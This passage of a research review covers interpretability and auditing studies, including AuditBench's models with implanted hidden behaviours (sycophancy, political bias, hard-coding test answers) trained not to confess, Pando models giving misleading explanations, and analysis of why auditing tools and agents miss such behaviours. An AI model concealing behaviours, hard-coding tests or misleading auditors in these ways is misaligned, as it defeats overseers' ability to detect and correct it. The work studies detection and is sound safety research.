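Refinement raised the pass rate on all three scores from 8% for first versions to 80% for final versions, over 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. But DAFI can see the scores while it works, keeps the version that scores best, and learns skills from repairs that raised the scores. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning what scores well on these tests. The pass rate is also sensitive to the threshold. It would fall from 80% to 50% if A and B both had to reach 0.9, and to 16% if the relation needed the top rating of 5.

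### DAFI against other methods

Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE on explaining what activates a feature, and with Token Change, a one-shot method, on explaining what the feature promotes. They also gave DAFI's tools to the coding agent Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and asked it for all three hypotheses. The Claude Code results cover 25 features, and the others cover 100.

| Method | Input score | Output score | Relation (1–5) | Tokens per feature |
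|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 78.3% | – | – | 0.80 million |
| Token Change | – | 27.8% | – | 0.005 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.76 million |

Better experiments are only part of the reason for DAFI's lead over SAGE. Before any refinement, DAFI's labels already had an input score of 82.1%. Its instructions call for explicit exclusions in each label, which should help with prompts that fall just outside the label, where SAGE did worst.

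Given enough tokens, Claude Code produced passing explanations for 19 of the 25 features (76%), close to DAFI's overall rate of 80%. DAFI's main advantage over a general coding agent is therefore efficiency, since Claude Code used about 17 times as many tokens. DAFI could also use skills from its work on earlier features, whereas Claude Code's instructions covered only one feature at a time.

The language model that wrote the hypotheses also judged them, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the judgements. The two models agreed on whether the output score passed for 87% of features, and on the relation for 80%. Two of the researchers also rated 40 features without seeing the scores. On whether the relation was plausible, one agreed with DAFI for 95% of these features and the other for 92.5%.

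### How often the two ends differ

For 215 features, the input and output hypotheses both passed, so the team could compare them. In 29% of these features, the input and output concepts were the same. One such feature responds to construction materials and promotes words like "mortar" and "limestone". In 64%, the concepts were different but related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In the remaining 7%, the concepts had no clear connection. One of these features responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

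The exact percentages depend on how one distinguishes the same concept from a related one. DAFI counts a feature that responds to trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading" as a shift in meaning, but someone else might describe both the trucks and the promoted words as "road haulage". The two human raters agreed on the category for only 70% of features. Even so, a user could not learn from a label based only on exemplars that the tourism feature promotes the names of particular places.

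Knowing both what activates a feature and how it affects the output also helped with steering. The team took 500 concepts from AxBench, a public steering benchmark, each paired with a feature in Gemma 2 2B. A language model read DAFI's interpretations and scores and predicted which features would steer Gemma well. On a measure of steering success that didn't use DAFI's own scores, the selected features scored 23% higher than the full set, averaged over different numbers of features kept. An existing filter, which considers only how strongly a feature affects the output, did slightly worse than no filter. An earlier study had found that this filter helped on the larger Gemma 2 9B, but that study also used a different judge, instructions and method of choosing the steering strength, so it is unclear why the results differ.

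## From February 2026: whether interpretability tools help auditing agents

Anthropic's 2025 investigator seemed to do better with interpretability tools, but it had played only one auditing game, with one subject model. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026 and later revised, makes the same kind of comparison on 56 models. It measures each tool by its uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it.

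The agent and the subject models stay the same in both conditions, so a behaviour that the agent would have found just by chatting with the subject model doesn't count towards a tool's uplift. Uplift can also be negative, because an agent that follows misleading results from a tool has less time for anything else.

### 56 models with hidden behaviours

The team trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and a third hard-codes the answers to the tests when given impossible programming problems.

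The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on demonstrations, mixing 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour. Many models admitted their behaviour too readily to be a realistic test, so the team trained the models not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The 56 models cover every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two levels of this further training.

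The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the subject model and set that model's system prompt, and in most conditions it also gets one extra kind of tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. This is a generous rule, but it is the same for every tool.

With 16 investigations per model, each tool's success rate is based on 896 runs, so a difference of more than four or five percentage points between two tools is unlikely to be due to chance. But all the runs involve the same 14 behaviours, and the ranking could change with different ones.

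### Success by tool

Three of the black-box tools get the subject model to write something other than an ordinary reply. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the reply and the model continues. With user sampling, the model writes the user's message. With text completion, it continues text that isn't formatted as a conversation. In the basic version of each tool, the agent works on one input at a time. In the batch version, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent reads all the results.

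| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batch text completion | 58.0% |
| Batch user sampling | 53.2% |
| Batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| Basic versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the batch versions gave any uplift, of 16 to 23 points. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the underlying methods are valuable but that agents need help to use them. Some of the gain may come from the agent seeing more of the subject model, because tool output doesn't count towards the 25,000 tokens and a single request can return a hundred results. The team didn't test a batch version of ordinary chat, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from volume.

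In the Petri condition, the agent could read 50 conversations that the red-teaming agent had already held with the subject model. This lowered the overall success rate but helped with some behaviours. The agent identified the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it had only chat. For the models that show unusually strong concern for animal welfare, the number of successful runs fell from 60 with only chat to 37.

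The five white-box tools were SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and two kinds of steering. Among models with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% for those that had learned from demonstrations. Among models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for those that had learned from documents and by 3.8 for those that had learned from demonstrations.

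These four groups are the same size, so the average uplift of the white-box tools was close to zero. Honesty steering accounts for much of this. The other four tools averaged an uplift of about three points, still far below the batch tools' average.

White-box tools did make a large difference in some cases. One model criticises proposals to regulate AI, but only when a specific law comes up. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with SAE features, several of which concerned AI governance. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with either batch prefilling or batch text completion, so even here it didn't need access to the model's internals.

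### How the training method changes the difficulty

How a model learned its behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. In that group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

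Batch text completion shows the effect most clearly. It found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned from documents, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the others. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour will probably produce similar text when it continues a passage. The 58.0% probably overstates how well this tool would work on a model that developed an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training, because that model may never have seen a description of the behaviour.

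### Why the right evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent by giving the tools' output directly to a language model. Some tools that did well in this test did not improve the agent's performance. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the explanation is that agents don't use the tools they have. In two thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied words that the subject model would probably have written anyway. Batch tools help because the auxiliary model generates varied inputs for the agent.

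A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confess to faults they don't have, and the agent then investigates the false confession. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the subject model only about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, the agent tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with only chat almost never raised.

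The hardest problem is getting from a clue to the right hypothesis. On the model that hard-codes test answers, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The relevance of these features is clear to anyone who knows the hidden behaviour, but the agent missed it. It asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking whether the model's programs worked on new inputs. One of the team's tests without an agent doesn't measure this difficulty, because its grader knows the hidden behaviour and only has to recognise a relevant clue.

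The team expects the gap to narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak agent by late 2026 standards. But a stronger agent can't use information the tool doesn't provide.

### What activation oracles can read

Activation oracles did better than most white-box tools in AuditBench, beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made them by training a copy of a language model to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". At each placeholder, the software adds an activation v from the subject model to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

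h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples to answer questions about a system prompt, classify text, and predict the words before or after the point an activation came from. None of the examples included activations from a model with an implanted behaviour.

The oracle could still uncover some implanted secrets. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Asked a single question, the oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that follow hidden encoded instructions, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

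These results are for the oracle alone, but an agent also has to decide what to ask and which answers to believe. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the public oracles for Qwen3 often give answers too vague to disprove, and confidently invent details when pressed. Many apparent successes also come from "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the words near the activation and answers from those, so an agent that already has the conversation learns nothing new. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) therefore recommends tests that a language model can't pass by reading the text alone.

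Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that an oracle becomes unreliable at detecting an unwanted behaviour if the base model used to train it already had that behaviour. Researchers who implant a behaviour can avoid this problem by training the oracle on the original model. But if a production model picked up the behaviour gradually, there may be no clean version to use.

### Pando: when the model's own explanation can't be trusted

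In AuditBench, a tool might help only because it gets the model to reveal information in its answers. In *Pando* (April 2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues tried to separate this effect from the benefit of information that only the model's internals provide. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about a car, such as its year, colour and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these facts.

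A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on facts that the rule doesn't use. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

The system being tested receives ten random cases with the model's decisions, plus one tool's output on those cases. GPT-5.1 uses these to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new cases. Zhong and colleagues call this system an agent, but it can't choose its own experiments. Pando therefore mainly tests what the tools reveal and provides little evidence about how well an agent would use them.

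The table gives the share of new decisions predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models per column. The margins of error are about two points.

| Information added to the ten cases | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
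| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanations were truthful. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching, a related method, clearly helped. A gradient here measures how much the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would change if its representation of one fact changed slightly, so it is directly relevant to whether the decision depends on that fact.

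The other tools mostly showed which facts were in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues scored each fact with each tool and looked at what explained the variation in the scores. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation with relevance patching but only 2% with the logit lens, where 47% depended on which fact it was.

The team also gives a limit on how much any tool can help. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X, D the ten known cases, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

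√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much W reveals about Y that the rest doesn't. If the explanation already gives away the rule, I is zero and no tool can help, however accurate it is.

The gains from relevance patching are modest. It scored 78.7% on the models with misleading explanations, while a simple program that knew the rules were decision trees, and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten cases, scored 78.5%. The tool was much better at finding which facts mattered than at predicting decisions, probably because ten cases are rarely enough to determine the exact thresholds. Without explanation training, it raised the score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100.

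Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code try to improve on these methods. It tested 78 versions of the system in about 25 hours, for about $600. The best version scored 82.7% on the car scenario, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching. It combined existing methods more effectively but found no new source of information.

### Behaviours that nobody implanted

CHIVE, the Anthropic pipeline that investigates unexpected behaviours by editing prompts, can also produce a test for interpretability tools. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used it to build one in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They studied ordinary releases of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, and took most of the prompts from real conversations with chatbots.

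In one case, a user asked Gemma to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after CHIVE's agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b". Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

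A second agent then judges a claim about each such experiment, for example that renaming the parameters would change how often the mistake occurs by at least 30 points. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. The agent reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also call one tool up to five times. The tool is an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which comes from Anthropic's 2026 auditing work and turns activations into text.

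None of the tools improved the agent's performance. The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the agent rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. On Gemma, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the predicting agent, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

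This result is hard to attribute to a weak agent, though the AuditBench result might be due to one. The tools changed the agent's answers, but the helpful and harmful changes cancelled out. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but not whether one caused the other. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

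The agent could read activations but not change them, which ruled out steering and activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues had to impose this limit because an agent that could intervene would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The study therefore doesn't show that white-box experiments are useless. It also doesn't show how much the agent's predictions could have improved, since some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

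Interpretability tools might still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but in the best public examples, older Claude models could often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. The NLA had led researchers to why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian and ignored a faulty calculator. Karvonen and colleagues described these behaviours to the older models, without the causes, and asked for five hypotheses. For the Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.1's first guess was the real cause, badly translated training data, in nine of ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 had it among its first three guesses in six of ten. Both models guessed the cause of the calculator case first every time.

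The people who wrote these descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the hard part of these investigations was probably working out which of several plausible causes was right, rather than coming up with them, and the tools did not help with that.

### Do implanted behaviours resemble natural ones?

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the behaviours in those games were implanted. A model trained to keep the word "tree" secret may have the concept of a tree active at the start of every reply, even when nobody has mentioned trees. An auditor only has to look for a concept that doesn't belong. Gemma's mistake about randomNum leaves no such clue, because the words that caused it, "max" and "min", were already in the prompt.

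In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the way a behaviour is trained into a model affects how easily tools can find it. (A model with an implanted behaviour is called a "model organism".) They gave small models one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They implanted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that all versions showed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool could find the habit should then come mainly from how the model had learned it.

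Detection rates differed widely between training methods, and the method that made a habit easiest to detect varied with the habit, the tool and the base model. The most realistic method mixed examples of the habit into one of the later stages of the model's normal training. Activation oracles identified the habit in models trained this way only 10.8% of the time, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the training methods.

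The team also trained 96 "students" by having a fresh model of a different type imitate the replies of a model with the habit. The oracles averaged 16.3% success on students. Students may be harder to read because they learn the habit from ordinary-looking replies, without the artificial style of the original training data. In these tests, the oracles could also compare each model's activations with those of the model before training, an advantage a real auditor might lack.

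Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers often do to make an implanted behaviour more realistic, had no reliable effect on how hard the behaviour was to find. In eight comparisons using oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

Narrow training can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that they had lost some of their ability to chat and that their written reasoning had become easy to tell from the original model's. The researchers retrained the models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies instead of copying a given one. This repaired much of the damage. The logit lens also tended to become more useful on the models whose general abilities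 recovered most.

That complicates an argument Zhong and colleagues make for Pando, that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed on real models. If the training damaged what the logit lens reads, the tool could do better on an undamaged model. AuditBench had a similar problem in its first version, where a mistake in the training data made many models continue their replies by inventing the user's next message. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

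Wang and colleagues also suggest moving a model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained.

In one model with an implanted bias about patients' age, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and medical accuracy moved back towards the original model's as q fell.

They then had an agent audit 163 models with implanted medical biases about patients' age, sex or race. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. How close a model stayed to the original didn't have a consistent effect either. For race, more accurate models revealed more about the bias through a method related to the logit lens. For sex, models that had kept more of their chat ability revealed less. So no single correction seems to turn results on implanted behaviours into results on natural ones.

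The case for continuing to implant behaviours is that researchers can't measure a tool's reliability without knowing the right answers. Karvonen and colleagues point out that interpretability tools matter most when nothing else can check them, such as when researchers ask whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Errors in these cases would go unnoticed, so researchers have to estimate the error rate on cases where they know the answer. Both Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which training method produces models most like real cases.

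CHIVE provides known answers without implanting behaviours, but only for behaviours that a change to the prompt can switch on or off. It also excludes any behaviour that appears in fewer than 30% of replies to a prompt. Researchers still have to implant rarer behaviours to test tools on them.

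## From March 2026: agents that explain circuits

Researchers who implant a behaviour in a model know what an audit should find. For circuits, the closest substitute for that knowledge is published research in which a few teams worked out by hand what each component does. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues built an agent to explain six of these circuits and compared its explanations with the published ones. Much of their paper is about why such comparisons can mislead.

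Software can already find the circuit by patching or ablating components and keeping the ones that affect the output, so the agent doesn't have to. The result is a list of parts, such as "layer 9, head 9", and the slow work is finding out what each part contributes.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known published circuit finishes sentences about two people, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. They traced this to 26 attention heads. The core of the circuit works in three steps:

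1. Duplicate-token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Some of the other heads support the first step, and two make the right answer less likely. Backup heads copy the name only when researchers ablate the regular name movers. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their account failed the hardest of their own tests, so this answer key was incomplete from the start.

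### How the agent studies a head

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and studies one component at a time. It receives some example prompts and the position in the text where the component matters. Its main tools are activation patching, the logit lens, and attention patterns, which show which tokens a head attends to.

The logit lens borrows the last step of the subject model's own computation. To predict the next token, a transformer turns its final activations h into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

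scores = W_U · norm(h),

where W_U is a matrix learned in training and norm rescales the activations. The logit lens applies the same step to activations from an earlier layer, or to the output of a single head. If a head's output gives "Mary" a high score, the head is probably pushing the model towards "Mary".

The lens is quick and needs no extra training, but it can only decode information that is already in the form of a next-token prediction. An S-inhibition head, for example, affects where later heads attend, so its output need not resemble any particular word. The lens also can't show whether the model uses what a head writes. The agent's instructions therefore require patching.

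Once the agent has described every component, Claude reads all the descriptions and groups the components by function.

### One round of experiments

Haklay and colleagues published the agent's work on head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers. In the first results, the head put 81% to 87% of its attention from the final "to" on the name of the person who wasn't giving anything. The logit lens often gave that name a probability above 0.9.

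The agent proposed five hypotheses. One was that the head finds the recipient of a gift. Another was that it finds whoever isn't acting, whatever the verb, and a third was that it just attends to names near the start of the text. These make different predictions on new prompts, so the agent wrote some:

| New prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" | Whether the verb has to be about giving |
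| "Jennifer and Stephen went to the station. Stephen gave a necklace to" | Whether the order of the names matters |
| "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to" | Whether the names have to be people |

(The last prompt comes from another example of the agent's experiments on this task.) The agent also planned a test with three people and a patching experiment.

The agent concluded that the head identifies human recipients. It reported that ablating the head lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16, and that the head did not respond in the same way to companies.

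Much of this fits the published account, but the agent attributed to this head a function that other heads perform. According to Wang and colleagues, a name mover copies whichever name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads keep it from attending to "John". When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a given name, that name was among its top five predictions more than 95% of the time. An agent that studies one head at a time can easily miss this division of labour. This agent could have ablated the S-inhibition heads and checked whether the name mover then attended to "John".

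The agent also concluded that the head carries information about position, not about a specific name, because patching did not transfer names. This is hard to reconcile with the agent's logit-lens results, in which the head's output strongly favoured a specific name. The instructions may have contributed to this conclusion, since they contain repeated questions about whether a component carries "semantic or positional" information, as if it had to be one or the other.

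### Six tasks and a one-shot rival

The six tasks use four or five words of context in some cases and a long list of facts in others:

| Task | Subject model | Example | Answer | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | "… John gave a drink to" | Mary | 18 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | The same kind of sentence | Mary | 14 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | 12 |
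| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | "The Chief Executive Officer" → "CE" | O | 8 |
| Coloured objects | A larger GPT-2 | A blue pencil, a black necklace; what colour is the pencil? | Blue | 27 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q; Box F contains the | Apple | 61 |

The first circuit has 18 heads here instead of 26 because the team left out the backup heads.

GPT-5 judged how well the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The team used three accuracy measures, including component functionality accuracy, which concerns the role given to each head, and component assignment accuracy, which concerns whether the agent grouped the heads as the original paper did.

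By these measures, the agent looked competitive with human experts. But a one-shot version, also running on Claude Opus 4.1, did about as well, even though the agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component, or about 256 calls for the 18 heads of the first circuit.

Haklay and colleagues think the scoring is partly responsible, because it doesn't measure how a system reached its answer. If the agent discovers that a name mover behaves differently with companies, it gets no credit, because the published description of the head doesn't mention companies. A lucky guess that matches the description gets full marks. Unlike the accuracy measures used here, MechEvalAgent, the checking system from Tan and others, evaluates the process.

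Another possible explanation is that the extra experiments didn't teach the agent much about these heads. The scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Mistakes in the answer key

A system also loses marks for disagreeing with a published explanation that is wrong. The team checked an attention head that an earlier paper had called a "previous-token" head. Such a head should attend mainly to the token just before the current one, but this one did so in only 42% of 150 texts. An agent that reported this accurately could score worse than one that repeated the label.

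The entity-tracking circuit has the same problem on a larger scale. The original paper described 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the right box and copy it to the output. After noticing disagreements with this description, Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 heads on 500 examples. Only 12 heads attended most strongly to the correct object in at least half of the examples.

Some of the other heads may still help fetch values. Each prompt contains several objects, so a head that picks the right one 40% of the time could be useful. But it is hard to call head 5 in layer 24 a value fetcher. It attended most to the correct object in only 17% of examples, and in 66% the logit lens showed it favouring a wrong one.

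The published groups also sometimes overlap. Head 23 in layer 11 of this circuit appears in three of the four groups. A system that put it in only one group would not match the answer key, even if that group described the head's main function.

### Answers the model already knew

The original indirect-object paper is famous in this field, and language models have it in their training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the circuit, without letting it run experiments or search the web. Claude named the paper and listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by number. It also added two wrong heads to the duplicate-token group and at one point described the task backwards. Despite these errors, an agent that remembered this much could pass the evaluation without running any experiments on the subject model.

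GPT-5, which marked the answers, had also memorized parts of the circuit. This could affect the marking, because a judge that has memorized a head's published role may interpret a vague description as matching that role.

It would have been easy to miss that Claude recognised the task, because it never mentioned this while analysing the circuit. Most of its explanations used different terms from the paper, and many were imperfect, so they looked like independent analysis. One clue was that the one-shot system called head 9 in layer 9 a "name mover", the paper's exact term.

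For entity tracking, Claude said it didn't recognise the circuit and couldn't name the heads, but it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one. In its guess, early heads link each object with its box, and later heads look up the right box and copy its contents. This is a sensible way to do the task, so a model might propose it from general knowledge of transformers, even without having read the paper. Either way, a good guess earns marks that were meant for experimental evidence.

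### Scrambling the results

To find out whether Claude relied on its experiments or its memory, the team corrupted the results before Claude saw them. For each tool, they shuffled the real values and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result.

Claude gets the real result at α = 0 and only shuffled values at α = 1. If it were reciting the paper, the corruption should make little difference.

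Accuracy for both the agent and the one-shot system stayed nearly the same until α reached about 0.7, then fell sharply. Claude could have ignored the results and answered from memory, but both systems produced worse explanations when the results were nonsense, so neither was purely reciting.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on "Mary" and the shuffling moves this to "store". At α = 0.7, Claude would see about 27% on "Mary" and 63% on "store", which looks like strong evidence for the wrong word. But if the shuffled peak lands on a different word in each prompt while the attention on "Mary" stays at 27%, a careful reader could still find the pattern, and someone who already knew the answer could find it more easily.

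Haklay and colleagues consider both explanations possible. The test also can't show how much memory helped when the results were clean. Claude might use what it remembers whenever the evidence seems to fit, and drop it only when the evidence is plainly inconsistent.

A sharper test would be to renumber the heads within each layer, which wouldn't change what the model computes but would make a memorised list of head numbers wrong. An agent that still called "layer 9, head 9" a name mover would show that it was relying on memory. Remembering the general algorithm could still help an agent.

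### Swapping heads instead of marking answers

The team also proposed a measure that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads perform the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so these swaps can test whether a system has grouped interchangeable heads together.

Each head has two sets of weights that matter here. The KQ weights decide where the head looks, and the OV weights decide what it copies from there. For each pair of heads, the team swapped one set at a time and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

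dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. The team averaged over 40 examples of each task.

A standard statistic, the silhouette score, then rates the grouping. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head scores

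(b − a) / max(a, b).

The result is close to 1 if the head fits well in its group and negative if it would fit better in another. The table gives average scores for each grouping.

| Task | Random | Published | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
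| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

(The greater-than circuit is missing, presumably because its attention heads all belong to one published group.)

Both systems did better than random grouping on every task, and neither was consistently better than the other. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the agent's mean score was 0.11 higher, but individual runs varied by about as much. The best one-shot run matched the published grouping on that task, but the best agent run did not.

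In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to be closer to the published ones, most clearly for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small (a rank correlation of 0.74). But for the same task in Pythia, the correlation was 0.03. Running the agent several times and keeping the grouping with the best silhouette score would therefore probably help on this task in GPT-2 small but not in Pythia.

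Swapping also has limitations. Two heads that barely affect the output will look interchangeable whatever they do. Two heads in different layers might have the same function but write their results in different forms, so swapping their weights breaks the model. The measure also concerns only the grouping, so an agent could put all the name movers together, describe them as punctuation heads and get a perfect score. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

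### Circuits with known programs

Researchers can also avoid memorised answers by using circuits that nobody has written about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs. One transformer outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its first MLP block marks each "x", and a later attention head computes the fraction. The program's code provides the right answer for each component. The researchers left out two indirect-object circuits from the same collection because an agent might remember the published work on them.

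The agent, HyVE, first observes a component's activations and forms a hypothesis about them. It then writes code for an intervention that tests the hypothesis. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three in total. Finally, it assigns each component to one of five categories, describes what the component does, and states what the whole circuit computes.

| Backbone model | Right category | Description score (0–1) | Right task | Code that ran without errors |
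|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The categories are the easiest part. One category covers 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time.

The agents were generally better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that nearly all the hypotheses from the three stronger models followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often missed part of the hypothesis.

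Testing did help, though. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks identified correctly fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude. It fell by only three points with GPT-5.4, as one would expect if half the tests never produced a result. Observation mattered at least as much for Claude, whose rate fell to 57% without it.

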